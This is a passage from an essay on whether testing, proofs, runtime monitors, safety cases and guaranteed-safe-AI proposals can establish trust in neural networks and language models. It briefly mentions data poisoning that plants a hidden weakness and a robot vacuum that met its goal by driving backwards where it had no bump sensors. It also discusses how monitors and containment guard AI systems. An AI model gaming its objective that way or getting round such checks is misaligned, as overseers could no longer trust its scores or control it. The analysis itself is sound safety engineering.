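Computer scientists usually base this argument on testing. David Bau's *In Code We Trust?* (2017) described the trust people then placed in AI as trust in testing. Developers tested speech and image networks far more than any employer would test a job applicant. Many of Bau's physician friends regarded a rigorous trial as the ultimate proof that something was useful, whatever the theory behind it. Bau presented this attitude sympathetically and then rejected it.

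One of his reasons was Dijkstra's argument that a program has too many possible inputs to test them all (2<sup>1000</sup> if it takes 1,000 bits of input). But someone who only wants to know how often the program fails can estimate that from a random sample of inputs. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population, which is why a poll of 1,000 voters works about as well in a large country as in a small one.

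Bau's other reason is harder to answer. A sample describes the world accurately only while the world stays the same, and people keep changing their technology, businesses and governments. Adversaries also immediately look for ways to beat any new computer system. Societies cope with unforeseen situations through rules, such as case law and construction standards, and Bau wanted code to follow rules that people can understand and use to predict what it will do. He accepted that tests would be enough if the world never changed and the possible situations were few. Those conditions nearly hold for a network that reads printed serial numbers in one factory, but not for one that monitors a city street.

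A good record can also mislead when conditions don't change. If a team keeps adjusting a network until it does well on the test data, the good score may be partly luck. Careful teams therefore keep separate data for training, adjustment and the final test, and decide in advance when to stop. Attackers who supply as little as 1 per cent of the training data can plant a weakness to exploit later. A system may also score well without doing its job. A robot vacuum cleaner that was supposed to avoid bumping into furniture learned to drive backwards, because it had no bump sensors at the rear to register collisions.

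A record also describes only one version of a system. When programmers repair a fault in ordinary software, the change often affects only a few parts, and they can concentrate their tests there. Retraining a network, however, can change its behaviour anywhere. Kang and Shaw point out that a retrained language model is not guaranteed to keep its earlier behaviour or improve at everything, so users may be relying on the record of a model that is no longer running.

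Kang and Shaw expect software engineering to absorb deep learning models, as it absorbed earlier ideas from AI that seemed impractical at first. Linked lists once shocked programmers because they used half of a computer's scarce memory, but they proved their worth within a few years. Kang and Shaw argue that each supposedly new problem has a familiar counterpart. Developers already use components whose code they have never seen and online services that change without notice. Many ordinary systems also lack a precise specification, and people judge them by whether they are fit for their purpose.

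Kang and Shaw would replace strict correctness with fitness for purpose. Like Meyer, they would demand more evidence where a failure would do more harm, but they also consider how closely people supervise the system. Formal proof is worth the effort when the harm would be great and there is little supervision, while users can tolerate a language model's error rate when the harm would be small and a person checks the output.

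The standard is sensible, but the comparison about opacity is loose, because the makers of an ordinary component, such as a car's brakes, understand it. Kang and Shaw show that most developers already rely on records, but not that everyone could do so if nobody understood the component. They also don't recommend relying on records alone. In 2024 they still placed generative AI outside the stable core of software engineering and advised developers to treat its outputs as suggestions to review.

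### Certainty and learning

Most defenders of records see the lack of a proof as a drawback that a good enough record can outweigh. Edward Lee, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks this drawback may be unavoidable. In *Certainty or Intelligence*, Lee (2024) argued that designers of autonomous systems want proof that only safe behaviour is possible, but also want the systems to adapt to circumstances never seen before. He called these goals contradictory and told his audience to choose between them.

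His first argument uses Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Lee treats a probability as a measure of someone's uncertainty. Let *S* be the statement that a car will stay in its lane, and let *O* be an observation of how it drives. The rule is

*P*(*S* | *O*) = *P*(*O* | *S*) × *P*(*S*) / *P*(*O*)

where *P*(*S*) is the probability of *S* before the observation and *P*(*S* | *O*) is its probability afterwards. Suppose that an engineer starts with *P*(*S*) = 0.9 and then sees the car drift towards the line. If such a drift has a probability of 0.1 when *S* is true and 0.8 when it is false, then *P*(*O*) is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.17. The new probability of *S* is 0.09 / 0.17, or about 0.53, so the drift has badly shaken the engineer's confidence.

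Suppose the engineer was certain at the start that *S* was true, so that *P*(*S*) = 1. Then *P*(*O*) equals *P*(*O* | *S*), the two cancel, and the result is still 1. If the engineer was certain that *S* was false, *P*(*S*) is 0, and so is the result. In both cases the observation changes nothing, and Lee concludes that certainty makes learning impossible.

The mathematics is correct, but it supports a much weaker conclusion than the one in the title. A person who is certain of *S* cannot learn anything more about *S* but can still learn about everything else. An engineer might be certain that a car cannot exceed 50 kilometres an hour, because its motor is mechanically limited, while the car's software keeps learning to recognise cyclists and icy roads. The argument also switches between two learners. The engineer is the one who is certain, but Lee wants the car to be adaptable, and the engineer's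 beliefs do not stop the car's software from adjusting its parameters.

A proof also doesn't justify a prior of exactly 1 for a statement about a real car, because it depends on assumptions, such as that the cameras work. An engineer who gives those assumptions a probability of 0.99 shouldn't be certain of *S*, and should conclude that an assumption was false if the car leaves its lane.

However, guaranteeing a property rules out every action that would violate it, including those that would be best in an emergency. A car that can never leave its lane, for example, cannot swerve around a child who runs into the road. Designers can make this trade-off one property at a time, without having to choose between certainty and intelligence as a whole.

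In addition to his argument from Bayes' rule, Lee argues that certainty comes from step-by-step reasoning, whereas the abilities of language models emerged from predicting text, and that methods of proof show no promise of scaling up to deep neural networks. If he is right, certainty about these networks is not currently possible, but this does not show that the two goals contradict each other.

His point about models is much stronger. He says a formal proof can provide confidence only in a model of a system, not in the system itself. Engineers can narrow the gap between the two for a computer chip, because they design the chip to match its model and reject any that do not. They cannot do this for a street or the weather, where the model has to fit the world and will always leave something out.

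Kang and Shaw describe a 1993 accident in which a Lufthansa airliner overran a wet runway as it landed, killing two people and injuring 56. The software's rule for activating reverse thrust relied on the assumption that the wheels of an aircraft on the ground would be turning above a certain speed. The assumption failed because the wheels aquaplaned. A proof that the software followed its rule would have been correct but would not have prevented the accident.

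Tests in the real world have a considerable advantage over proof because they can expose assumptions that nobody thought to write down. A landing on a wet enough runway would have exposed this one. But the record of an airliner that had landed only on dry runways would not have revealed it either, so Lee's point is no reason to prefer records to proofs in general. One of his suggestions for living with the conflict is to limit the actions that an AI system can take, much as flight-envelope protection limits what a pilot can make an aircraft do. Engineers who do this need to be confident in the mechanism that enforces the limit, and they can write a specification for that mechanism even if they cannot write one for the network.

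## The case for holding learned parts inside an engineered system

After major surgery, a patient may control a pump that can deliver a lethal dose of morphine. The patient presses a button when the pain gets worse, and nobody can prove that they will press it sensibly. Engineers therefore have to make the pump safe whatever the patient does, for instance by limiting the dose per hour. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses the pump as an example of a safe system with a part that nobody can verify. The third view of deep learning treats a trained network like this patient. Engineers do not have to specify or understand the network if they can specify the system around it and show that this system stays safe when the network is wrong.

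### Specifying the car instead of the pedestrian

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, worked out what this view would require of formal verification. They doubted that anyone could write a specification for a program that recognises people, and suggested changing the problem, as Parnas had. Engineers can instead require a moving car to keep a minimum distance from every object. This rule does not mention pedestrians or networks, and anyone with an accurate record of positions could check whether a car had broken it.

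A rule that a car must keep its distance also has to assign responsibility for each gap, because the car cannot keep its distance from a motorcyclist who rides up behind it. If the rule lets the car drive over a drifting plastic bag, some part of the car has to tell a bag from a small child, which brings back the problem of recognition. Engineers can avoid this by making the car stop for everything, but then it will often brake unnecessarily.

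To prove that a car obeys such a rule, a verifier needs a description of the car and a description of its surroundings. Jeannette Wing's *Trustworthy AI* writes the task as

*E*, *M* ⊨ *P*

which means that in the environment *E*, the system *M* satisfies the property *P*. Here *M* is the whole car, including its network, *E* is the traffic, roads and people around it, and *P* is the rule about distance. The proof does not apply to a street that behaves differently from *E*.

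Verifying the network itself is a separate task. *M* then stands for the network alone and *P* for a property such as robustness, which means that irrelevant changes to a picture do not change the output in ways that matter. Wing adds a description of the data, *D*:

*D*, *M* ⊨ *P*

*D* specifies which images the pedestrian network might be given. It is necessary because the property only has to hold for those images, not for every possible array of pixels, most of which look like random noise. The choice of *P* also depends on the job. In Wing's example, a network that finds cars on the road should ignore a dent in a door, but one that inspects new cars in a factory should not.

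Wing saw that this approach looks circular, because developers will probably describe unseen pictures with the same assumptions they used to build the network. If they forgot about snow when collecting the training pictures, they may forget it again when writing *D*, and the proof will still succeed. She suggested checking *D* with separate statistical methods, or starting with a description small enough for people to inspect and then refining it. These methods can find mistakes in *D*, but they are unlikely to reveal a condition that nobody has data on or has thought of. Ordinary verification has the same weakness, because somebody has to write *E* too. For example, the rule that failed on the wet runway assumed that an aircraft's wheels turn when it lands.

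Seshia and colleagues listed five obstacles to verifying systems with learned parts, and proposed a principle for dealing with each.

| Obstacle | Proposed principle |
|---|---|
| Nobody can list everything in rush-hour traffic that might matter | Identify the assumptions that a guarantee needs, check them while the system runs, and gather data about the surroundings |
| Nobody knows how to specify tasks such as recognising people | Specify the whole system, and use measures of degree for the learned parts |
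| Networks are too complicated to analyse directly, and may change as they learn | Use simplified models of them in proofs, and develop learning methods that supply explanations |
| Existing tools are poor at generating realistic test data, and mostly answer yes-or-no questions | Develop randomised and quantitative methods |
| No theory covers systems that combine learned and conventional parts | Construct learned parts from examples and specifications together, and combine proofs made in advance with checks during use |

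The first obstacle, modelling the system's surroundings, is probably the hardest. When engineers don't know how the surroundings will behave, they usually allow for any behaviour they cannot rule out. This works for computer chips, but if other drivers may do anything, one of them can always ram the car, and the verification tool will report a danger that no design could prevent. If the model allows too few behaviours, the proof will not cover real traffic.

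Seshia and colleagues therefore wanted engineers to find assumptions that the car can check for itself. If a proof holds as long as the road is dry and nobody ahead is closer than 30 metres, the car can measure both conditions and slow down as soon as either fails. It cannot check an assumption about what another driver intends. By 2017 the three researchers had extracted checkable assumptions only in simple cases, and they described their principles as a starting point.

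### What safety engineers want from a network

In the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee of engineers and computer scientists considered the same problem for cars, medical robots and power grids. Its first finding was that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and must reconcile them. Machine-learning researchers mostly measure how well a component works by itself, while safety engineers start from the harm a whole system could do. Safety engineers also often require error rates near one in a billion, far below those of any image classifier.

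The committee also found that current learned components fall short because they rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events. Training lowers the average penalty over many examples, so a situation that appears in one picture in 100,000 has little influence on the result, even if a mistake there would kill someone. The committee wanted developers to redesign these components to maintain a verified level of accuracy throughout their operational domain, the range of conditions in which a system is meant to work. But it accepted that learned components will never be perfect, so engineers have to design the rest of the system to cope with their errors.

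It asked researchers to improve four abilities of learned components:

- estimating uncertainty for each input, so that low uncertainty guarantees high accuracy and high uncertainty brings in a safeguard;
- tracing an error to the training data that caused it, or to conditions outside the operational domain;
- detecting inputs that the component has not learned to handle, such as an X-ray that shows a new disease;
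- remaining accurate despite a known range of disturbances.

Estimating uncertainty and detecting unfamiliar inputs matter most to this third view, because they let the rest of the system ignore the network when it is likely to be wrong. The National Academies describe one method, conformal prediction, which gives a set of labels that contains the right one with a stated probability, such as 99 per cent, rather than a single label. If a car's network gives the set "pedestrian or road sign" for a shape at the roadside, the car can slow down.

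However, the 99 per cent is an average over pictures like those engineers used to set up the method, so it may not hold in fog if they set it up in clear weather. The National Academies acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar inputs has a similar limitation. It works only if the training data vary in all the important ways that new cases will, and nobody can check this before the system goes into use. The committee therefore wanted operators to look for novel situations during use, collect data on them and retrain the network. This protects cars that meet a new situation later, but not the first car to meet it.

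The National Academies committee concluded that safe use of learned components requires a new engineering discipline that draws on machine learning and systems engineering. Its practitioners would specify how much training data a component needs and how the data must vary, much as engineers now specify the strength of a bolt. They would also divide each task into scenarios and estimate the possible harm in each, since failing to detect a pedestrian is worse than failing to detect a litter bin. The committee wants training to keep the risk, which is the probability of harm multiplied by its severity, below a set limit even if some scenarios are more common than expected.

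Calling for a new discipline implies that engineers do not yet know how to do all this, so the third view is partly a plan. It is most convincing where engineers can use methods they already have.

### Guarding a complex part with a simple one

One such method is the runtime monitor, a simpler component that watches another while it runs and takes over or stops it when it reaches a limit. In Sha's example, engineers have proved that a slow sorting program, Bubble Sort, is correct, but cannot verify a much faster one. They can still use the faster program if they run it inside a small verified component that lets it rearrange the numbers but not add, delete or change any.

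When the fast program finishes, the verified component goes through the list once to check that the numbers are in order. If the check fails, or the fast program takes too long, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, whatever the fast program does. Sha pointed out that a person could do the fast sorting, and so could a neural network.

This works because a sorted list is easy to check. Often nobody can check whether a command to a car or an aircraft is the right one. Sha's Simplex architecture only requires the monitor to determine whether the command is safe to try. It works in four steps:

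1. The complex controller, which may be a neural network, issues a command, such as a change of steering angle.
2. The monitor calculates what state the vehicle would be in after carrying it out.
3. If the simple, verified controller could keep the vehicle stable from that state, the vehicle carries out the command.
4. If not, the monitor rejects the command and the simple controller takes over.

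The argument that this is safe resembles the one for Quicksort. The vehicle starts in a state the simple controller can handle, and every command the monitor accepts leaves it in another such state, so the simple controller can always recover. The network may still steer jerkily or take a silly route, but it cannot make the vehicle unstable.

Sha set three conditions for the guarantee. The complex part must not be able to corrupt the monitor or the simple controller, both of these must run in time, and the simple controller must work despite every fault the engineers have allowed for. He cited the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated, while its secondary one uses rules that Boeing developed for the 747 and that had been in service for more than 25 years. The aircraft is supposed to stay within the range of conditions the secondary controller can handle while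 the normal one is flying it.

Simplex suits tasks such as keeping a vehicle stable, because sensors measure speed and angle directly and the monitor does not depend on the network. A monitor that protects pedestrians needs their positions, which the network was meant to supply. It could use lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and brake for anything in the way without recognising it. Engineers then have to decide how sensitive to make it, because the car will keep stopping for plastic bags if the monitor is too sensitive, and the monitor will fail to detect people if it is not sensitive enough.

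The method also needs a safe fallback. A car can usually stop, though not always safely on a motorway, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying. A fallback is harder still to define for a language model that gives medical advice. The model could decline to answer, but a monitor would first have to detect that the answer was dangerous, and it has no simple quantity, such as speed or angle, to measure.

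### When both parts fail together

Suppose a component fails once in 100 hours and its monitor misses one failure in 1,000. If the misses are independent of what caused the failure, a failure gets past the monitor only once in 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 hours, so engineers seem to have made a reliable system out of an unreliable part.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of the component's failures have a cause that also defeats the monitor, such as fog that blinds both the camera and the lidar. The monitor catches none of these failures and still misses one in 1,000 of the others. The number of unprotected failures per hour is

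0.01 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0005

or about one in 2,000 hours, which is 50 times as many as before. A better monitor would hardly help. If it missed only one in 10,000 of the other failures, the result would still be about one in 2,000 hours. Halving the share of failures with a common cause, to 2.5 per cent, would nearly double the time between unprotected failures. Engineers might not even notice the problem, because a test that plants faults in the component on a clear day will measure the one in 1,000 correctly but never produce the fog.

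The 5 per cent is only an assumption, but there is good evidence that separately built programs often fail together. Some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and letting the system follow the majority. They assumed the teams would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested this assumption with 27 students at universities in Virginia and California. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and was told not to discuss it with the others. Every program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it.

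They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases, which they estimated equalled about 20 years of unusual events in real use. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when independent failures at the same rates would have produced only about 126. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

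Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact mathematics but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, tested for an angle of zero but forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that the specification was not to blame for these mistakes. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how people develop the software would probably do little to prevent such failures.

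Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one application and might not extend to others. They concluded only that voting may be less reliable than engineers calculate by assuming independent failures, not that it is useless. A recent repetition supports both parts of that conclusion. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents, which are language models that write and test programs with the help of other software. Using different models and three programming languages, they obtained 48 programs that passed the initial tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

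Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed on about 387 cases, while a group of three that followed the majority failed on about 131. More than two-thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been far larger, with the average group failing less than once in a million cases. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous, so using a different AI model would not necessarily prevent them.

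A Simplex monitor should have less in common with the component it guards than a second version of that component would, because it does a different and simpler job. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's presentation of an earlier article by Sha, summarises Sha's view that reliability depends more on a simple and reliable core than on diverse components. This is a good reason to prefer a verified braking controller to a second neural network. If two networks learned from the same pictures and one monitors the other, they are more like the programs written by Knight and Leveson's students, and engineers should not multiply their failure rates together without evidence that they fail independently.

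### Standards and safety cases

Regulators have to decide how much of this evidence to demand. In aviation, developers must trace each function of a program to a written requirement and show by testing that the program meets it, including when equipment fails or sensors give bad data. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that this is difficult for a trained network because nobody wrote its rules. The regulator therefore also has to assess the training data, the validation methods and the limits within which the network works. American and European regulators are developing guidance for this.

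The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by how much authority they have, from those that assist people to those that act with little supervision. Its 2024 guidance covered systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but not the most autonomous ones. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that in September 2026 the agency was still moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation. The standards organisations EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE, in the United States, have also been working on a joint standard for developing learned components, ED-324/ARP6983.

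According to the National Academies, the car safety standard ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor, while ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as intended but meet a situation they cannot handle. A network that overlooks a pedestrian in a carnival costume falls under ISO 21448, because nothing in the car is broken. In December 2024 the International Organization for Standardization added ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification on AI in road vehicles, which is less settled than a full international standard. Such documents mainly set out what manufacturers should analyse and what evidence they should collect, and do not provide a way to prove that a network recognises pedestrians.

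Manufacturers in many industries present this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard is acceptable safety because no system is free of risk. The National Academies call a system safe when its risk is below what society tolerates, and that level differs between, for example, a military aircraft and an airliner.

A safety case for a self-driving shuttle might claim that the shuttle will injure people less often than an agreed rate on one route in dry weather. The shuttle's makers would support this with smaller claims: that the network detects pedestrians at a certain rate, that the lidar catches most of those it misses, and that the brakes can stop the shuttle in time. Each claim needs evidence, such as test results for the network and calculations for the brakes. The makers would also need to claim that the network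 and the lidar rarely fail together, and a critic could ask what evidence shows that this holds in fog.

A safety case therefore makes an argument easier to criticise but doesn't guarantee that it is sound. The company that wants to sell the shuttle usually writes the case, and may overlook the same dangers its engineers did. The method also depends on a definite use, and the National Academies point out that it succeeds only when the system operates in surroundings similar to those its designers considered.

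Safety cases are hard to apply to general-purpose AI. A shuttle has a route and a top speed, but a model in training has no single use, and its developers are still finding out what it can do. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, took the position that developers should have to produce safety cases before they continue frontier training runs, which produce the most capable models. Developers could still argue that the computers running the model are secure enough to contain it. That claim is about the surrounding system, and engineers can at least say what would count as a failure.

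### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious version of the third view is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 proposal by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Wing, Seshia and Ammann. They wanted guarantees even for AI systems far more capable than a pedestrian network. Their proposal applies Wing's *E*, *M* ⊨ *P* on a much larger scale and has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model.

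For an AI system that controls a power grid, the world model would describe the generators, the lines and how demand may vary, and the specification would set the maximum current for each line. The verifier would have to show that the system's plan keeps every line within its limit for any demand the model allows, or at least that the probability of an overload is below some small number. As with Sha's sorting program, it might be enough to check the result without understanding how the AI system found it.

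Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, objected that nobody can model the world well enough. The objection is weakest for the power grid, where engineers know the physics and can measure the currents. It is much stronger for an AI system that advises a government or designs a drug. A world model for the drug would have to predict its effects on human bodies, and good theories in medicine have repeatedly led to harmful treatments. The verifier could work perfectly and still approve a harmful drug, because the proof would apply to the world model, which could be wrong about the drug's effects on patients.

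Steve Omohundro, who also contributed to the proposal, defended this approach by arguing, in essence, that engineers can choose what to build. They do not have to predict everything a powerful AI system might cause if they can place simple devices, designed to have provable properties, between the system and whatever it could use to do harm. A machine that makes DNA, for example, could reject every order without a valid digital signature from an authorised person. Engineers would not need a model of the human body to prove that the machine's software checks signatures correctly.

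This is a good reply where dangerous actions have to pass through a few machines that engineers can redesign and guard against tampering. It does not work for an AI system that causes harm by persuading people, because there is no such machine to secure. Even in the DNA laboratory, the proof would cover only the signature check. Before signing, somebody would still have to judge whether the sequence was dangerous, and might well ask a neural network for advice.

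## How much testing can establish

A safety case for a self-driving shuttle must state how often the network overlooks a pedestrian, and the shuttle's makers can estimate this rate only by testing. A short calculation gives the lowest rate that a given amount of testing can support, and it applies to both trained networks and ordinary programs.

### Three divided by the number of tests

Suppose engineers show a network *n* pictures and it labels all of them correctly. Let *p* be its probability of getting a picture wrong, and assume that *p* is the same for every picture and that the mistakes are independent of each other. The probability of *n* correct labels in a row is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The engineers cannot conclude that *p* is zero, but they can rule out values so high that a perfect run would have been very unlikely, which by convention often means less than one chance in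 20. The highest value they cannot rule out is the one for which

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a network makes no mistakes on n test pictures, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. A network that makes no mistakes on 1,000 pictures could still be wrong about 3 times in 1,000. To be 95 per cent confident that a network makes less than one mistake in a million, engineers need to test it on 3 million pictures without a mistake. The limit rises to about 4.7/n if the network makes one mistake and 6.3/n if it makes two.

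The formula also works for hours of operation. A common target for critical systems in airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. The target seems less extreme for a whole fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, a system that just meets the target still has about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and every aircraft has many such systems.

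Other industries have set similar targets. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a short retrospective on their earlier article, Littlewood and Strigini mention that the protection system at the British nuclear power station Sizewell B was allowed to fail at most once in 10 million demands (occasions when it has to act). In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock did the calculation for self-driving cars, using the rates of death, injury and crashes on American roads as benchmarks.

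| Failure | Target or benchmark | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic failure of an airliner system | 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours |
| Failure of a safety processor for urban trains | 1 per trillion hours | 3 trillion hours |
| Failure of the protection system at Sizewell B | 1 per 10 million demands | 30 million demands |
| Death on US roads | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
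| Reported injury on US roads | 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Reported crash on US roads | 190 per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles |

Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. It would cover the distance needed for injuries in two months and the distance needed for deaths in 12.5 years. These are minimum distances, because real cars will have accidents. If the cars' death rate were 20 per cent below that of human drivers, testers would need about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years with the same fleet, to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the cars were safer. If the rate were only 5 per cent lower, they would need 215 billion miles.

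The distance is so long because a small difference between the rates of two rare events is hard to distinguish from chance. The distance falls quickly as the difference grows. If self-driving cars killed 80 per cent fewer people than human drivers, their makers would have an 87 per cent chance of showing that the cars are safer after about 580 million miles of driving.

### Ordinary programs have the same problem

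In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average it would run for about 10 billion hours before it failed. Testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

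Programmers usually repair a program after each failure, so Butler and Finelli also examined whether testers could extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. But at ten inputs a second, testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug alone.

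Littlewood and Strigini explained that repairs bring diminishing returns because testers tend to find the faults that cause the most failures first, and those that remain appear less and less often. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

They also express the limit as a simple rule. Someone who has no prior opinion about a program and sees it run for *t* hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another *t* hours. The probability that it will last another *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*), so after 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 9,000 is only one in ten.

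A more confident forecast requires good reasons for confidence before testing starts, and a company's earlier successes provide only limited evidence. Suppose its methods have produced a sufficiently reliable program ten times out of ten, and an observer knows nothing else about them. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of success next time of 11/12, or about 92 per cent, which would be good for a business program but very poor for aircraft software.

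Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini thought their message was still valid, although cheap computers had let engineers simulate far more tests. The engineers still have to trust the simulator and the procedure that decides whether each result is right. Littlewood and Strigini also denied ever having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its makers can afford.

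The arithmetic therefore gives no reason to trust ordinary programs more than networks. If a program is small and precisely specified, though, engineers may have good grounds beyond testing, perhaps including a proof, to believe that it has no faults. Its failure rate would then be zero, and they would not have to measure it. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, think that learned models are unlikely ever to be free of faults, because "the failures are too easy to find". Engineers therefore have to measure a network's failure rate.

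### Mistakes per picture and failures per hour

According to the National Academies, the best network at classifying ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, is 97.0 per cent accurate, whereas safety engineers expect 99.9999999 per cent accuracy, or one error in a billion. The network's error rate is 30 million times higher than that.

However, the numbers have different units. The accuracy is a share of pictures. The National Academies give no unit for one in a billion, but in aviation it is a rate per hour. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a network that gets 3 per cent of them wrong makes 1,080 mistakes an hour. Nearly all of these could be harmless. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, including more than 100 breeds of dog, and a car that mistakes a terrier for a spaniel can brake just as hard. If the network misses a pedestrian in one picture,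 it may well find her in the next one, a tenth of a second later. But if it misses her because she is wearing a carnival costume, it will probably miss her in all of them. The real gap could be much larger or smaller than a factor of 30 million, and nobody can calculate it from the accuracy alone, so engineers have to measure how often the whole car hits people.

The 97 per cent figure is also old, from a 2019 paper by Tan and Le. It is rather flattering because it is the share of pictures for which the right label was among the network's five best guesses. The network's first guess was right about 84 per cent of the time.

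### When the tests do not match the use

The 3/*n* formula only works if the tests resemble the conditions of use. Bensalem and colleagues define a network's probability of failure in a way that makes this clear. In slightly simpler notation, it is

Σ *O*(*x*) × [*N*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)]

where the sum covers every possible input *x*, *O*(*x*) is the probability of meeting that input in use, *N*(*x*) is the network's output and *f*(*x*) is the right output. The square bracket is 1 if the two outputs differ and 0 if they agree.

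Suppose a network gets 0.1 per cent of daytime pictures wrong and 5 per cent of night-time pictures wrong. If a tenth of the test pictures were taken at night, its test error rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.59 per cent. A taxi company that uses the same network and does half its driving at night will see an error rate of about 2.55 per cent, more than four times as high.

This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data in the test and the data in use. It affects ordinary software too. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that an operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. But a network may also lose accuracy through changes that nobody would expect to matter. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Networks scored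 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new pictures. The networks that did best on the old test mostly did best on the new one too, so the old test had ranked them well but overstated their accuracy on new pictures.

The National Academies describe a more recent case, in which a network trained by trial and error flew a racing drone around a track half a second faster than the Swiss champion. When the track changed slightly, the human champions won easily, so a test of the network on the original track would have been a poor guide to its performance on another.

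Two networks with the same score may react differently to such changes. In 2020 D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of the same network that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The copies did about equally well on ordinary test pictures, but their results varied much more on unusual ones, such as eye scans from a type of camera missing from the training data. This supports Duede's objection to relying on a single test score.

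Engineers can also overestimate *n*. At ten pictures a second, a car collects a million pictures in about 28 hours, but many show the same street, weather and people as the one before, so a network that makes no mistakes on them has not passed a million independent tests. If the pictures include only 500 different pedestrians, 500 is a more sensible value of *n* for the risk of missing one, and the upper limit is 3/500, or 0.6 per cent.

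To use the formula, somebody must also know *f*(*x*), the right output. A computer can check whether a list is in order, but people have to label photographs, and they make mistakes and sometimes disagree. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, the test cannot show that a network is wrong less than once in a million pictures, however many pictures the test contains. *Engineering Reliable Deep Learning Systems* (Santhanam, Farchi and Pankratius, 2019) states that learned systems have "no simple definition of a bug", because they have no specification. Once such a system is in use, its inputs usually come without labels, so its makers may not notice if it becomes less accurate. The paper therefore describes monitoring as essential for learned systems, whereas many ordinary programs work adequately without it.

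Testers of ordinary software can also judge their tests by measuring how much of the program's code the tests run. Researchers have tried a similar approach for neural networks, measuring how many of the units the test pictures activate. Bensalem and colleagues report that such measures are only weakly related to the number of defects, so a tester who activates more units will not necessarily find more defects.

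### Tests of language models

Language models can do so many things that testers have difficulty finding enough good tasks. SWE-bench Verified, for some time a leading test of their programming ability, consists of 500 problems from real software projects, each with automatic tests that check the model's solution. OpenAI had people check the problems before it published the collection in 2024. In February 2026 it audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4 per cent) had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Faulty tests lower a model's score and familiar problems raise it, so the score no longer showed clearly how well a model could program. OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value for this purpose.

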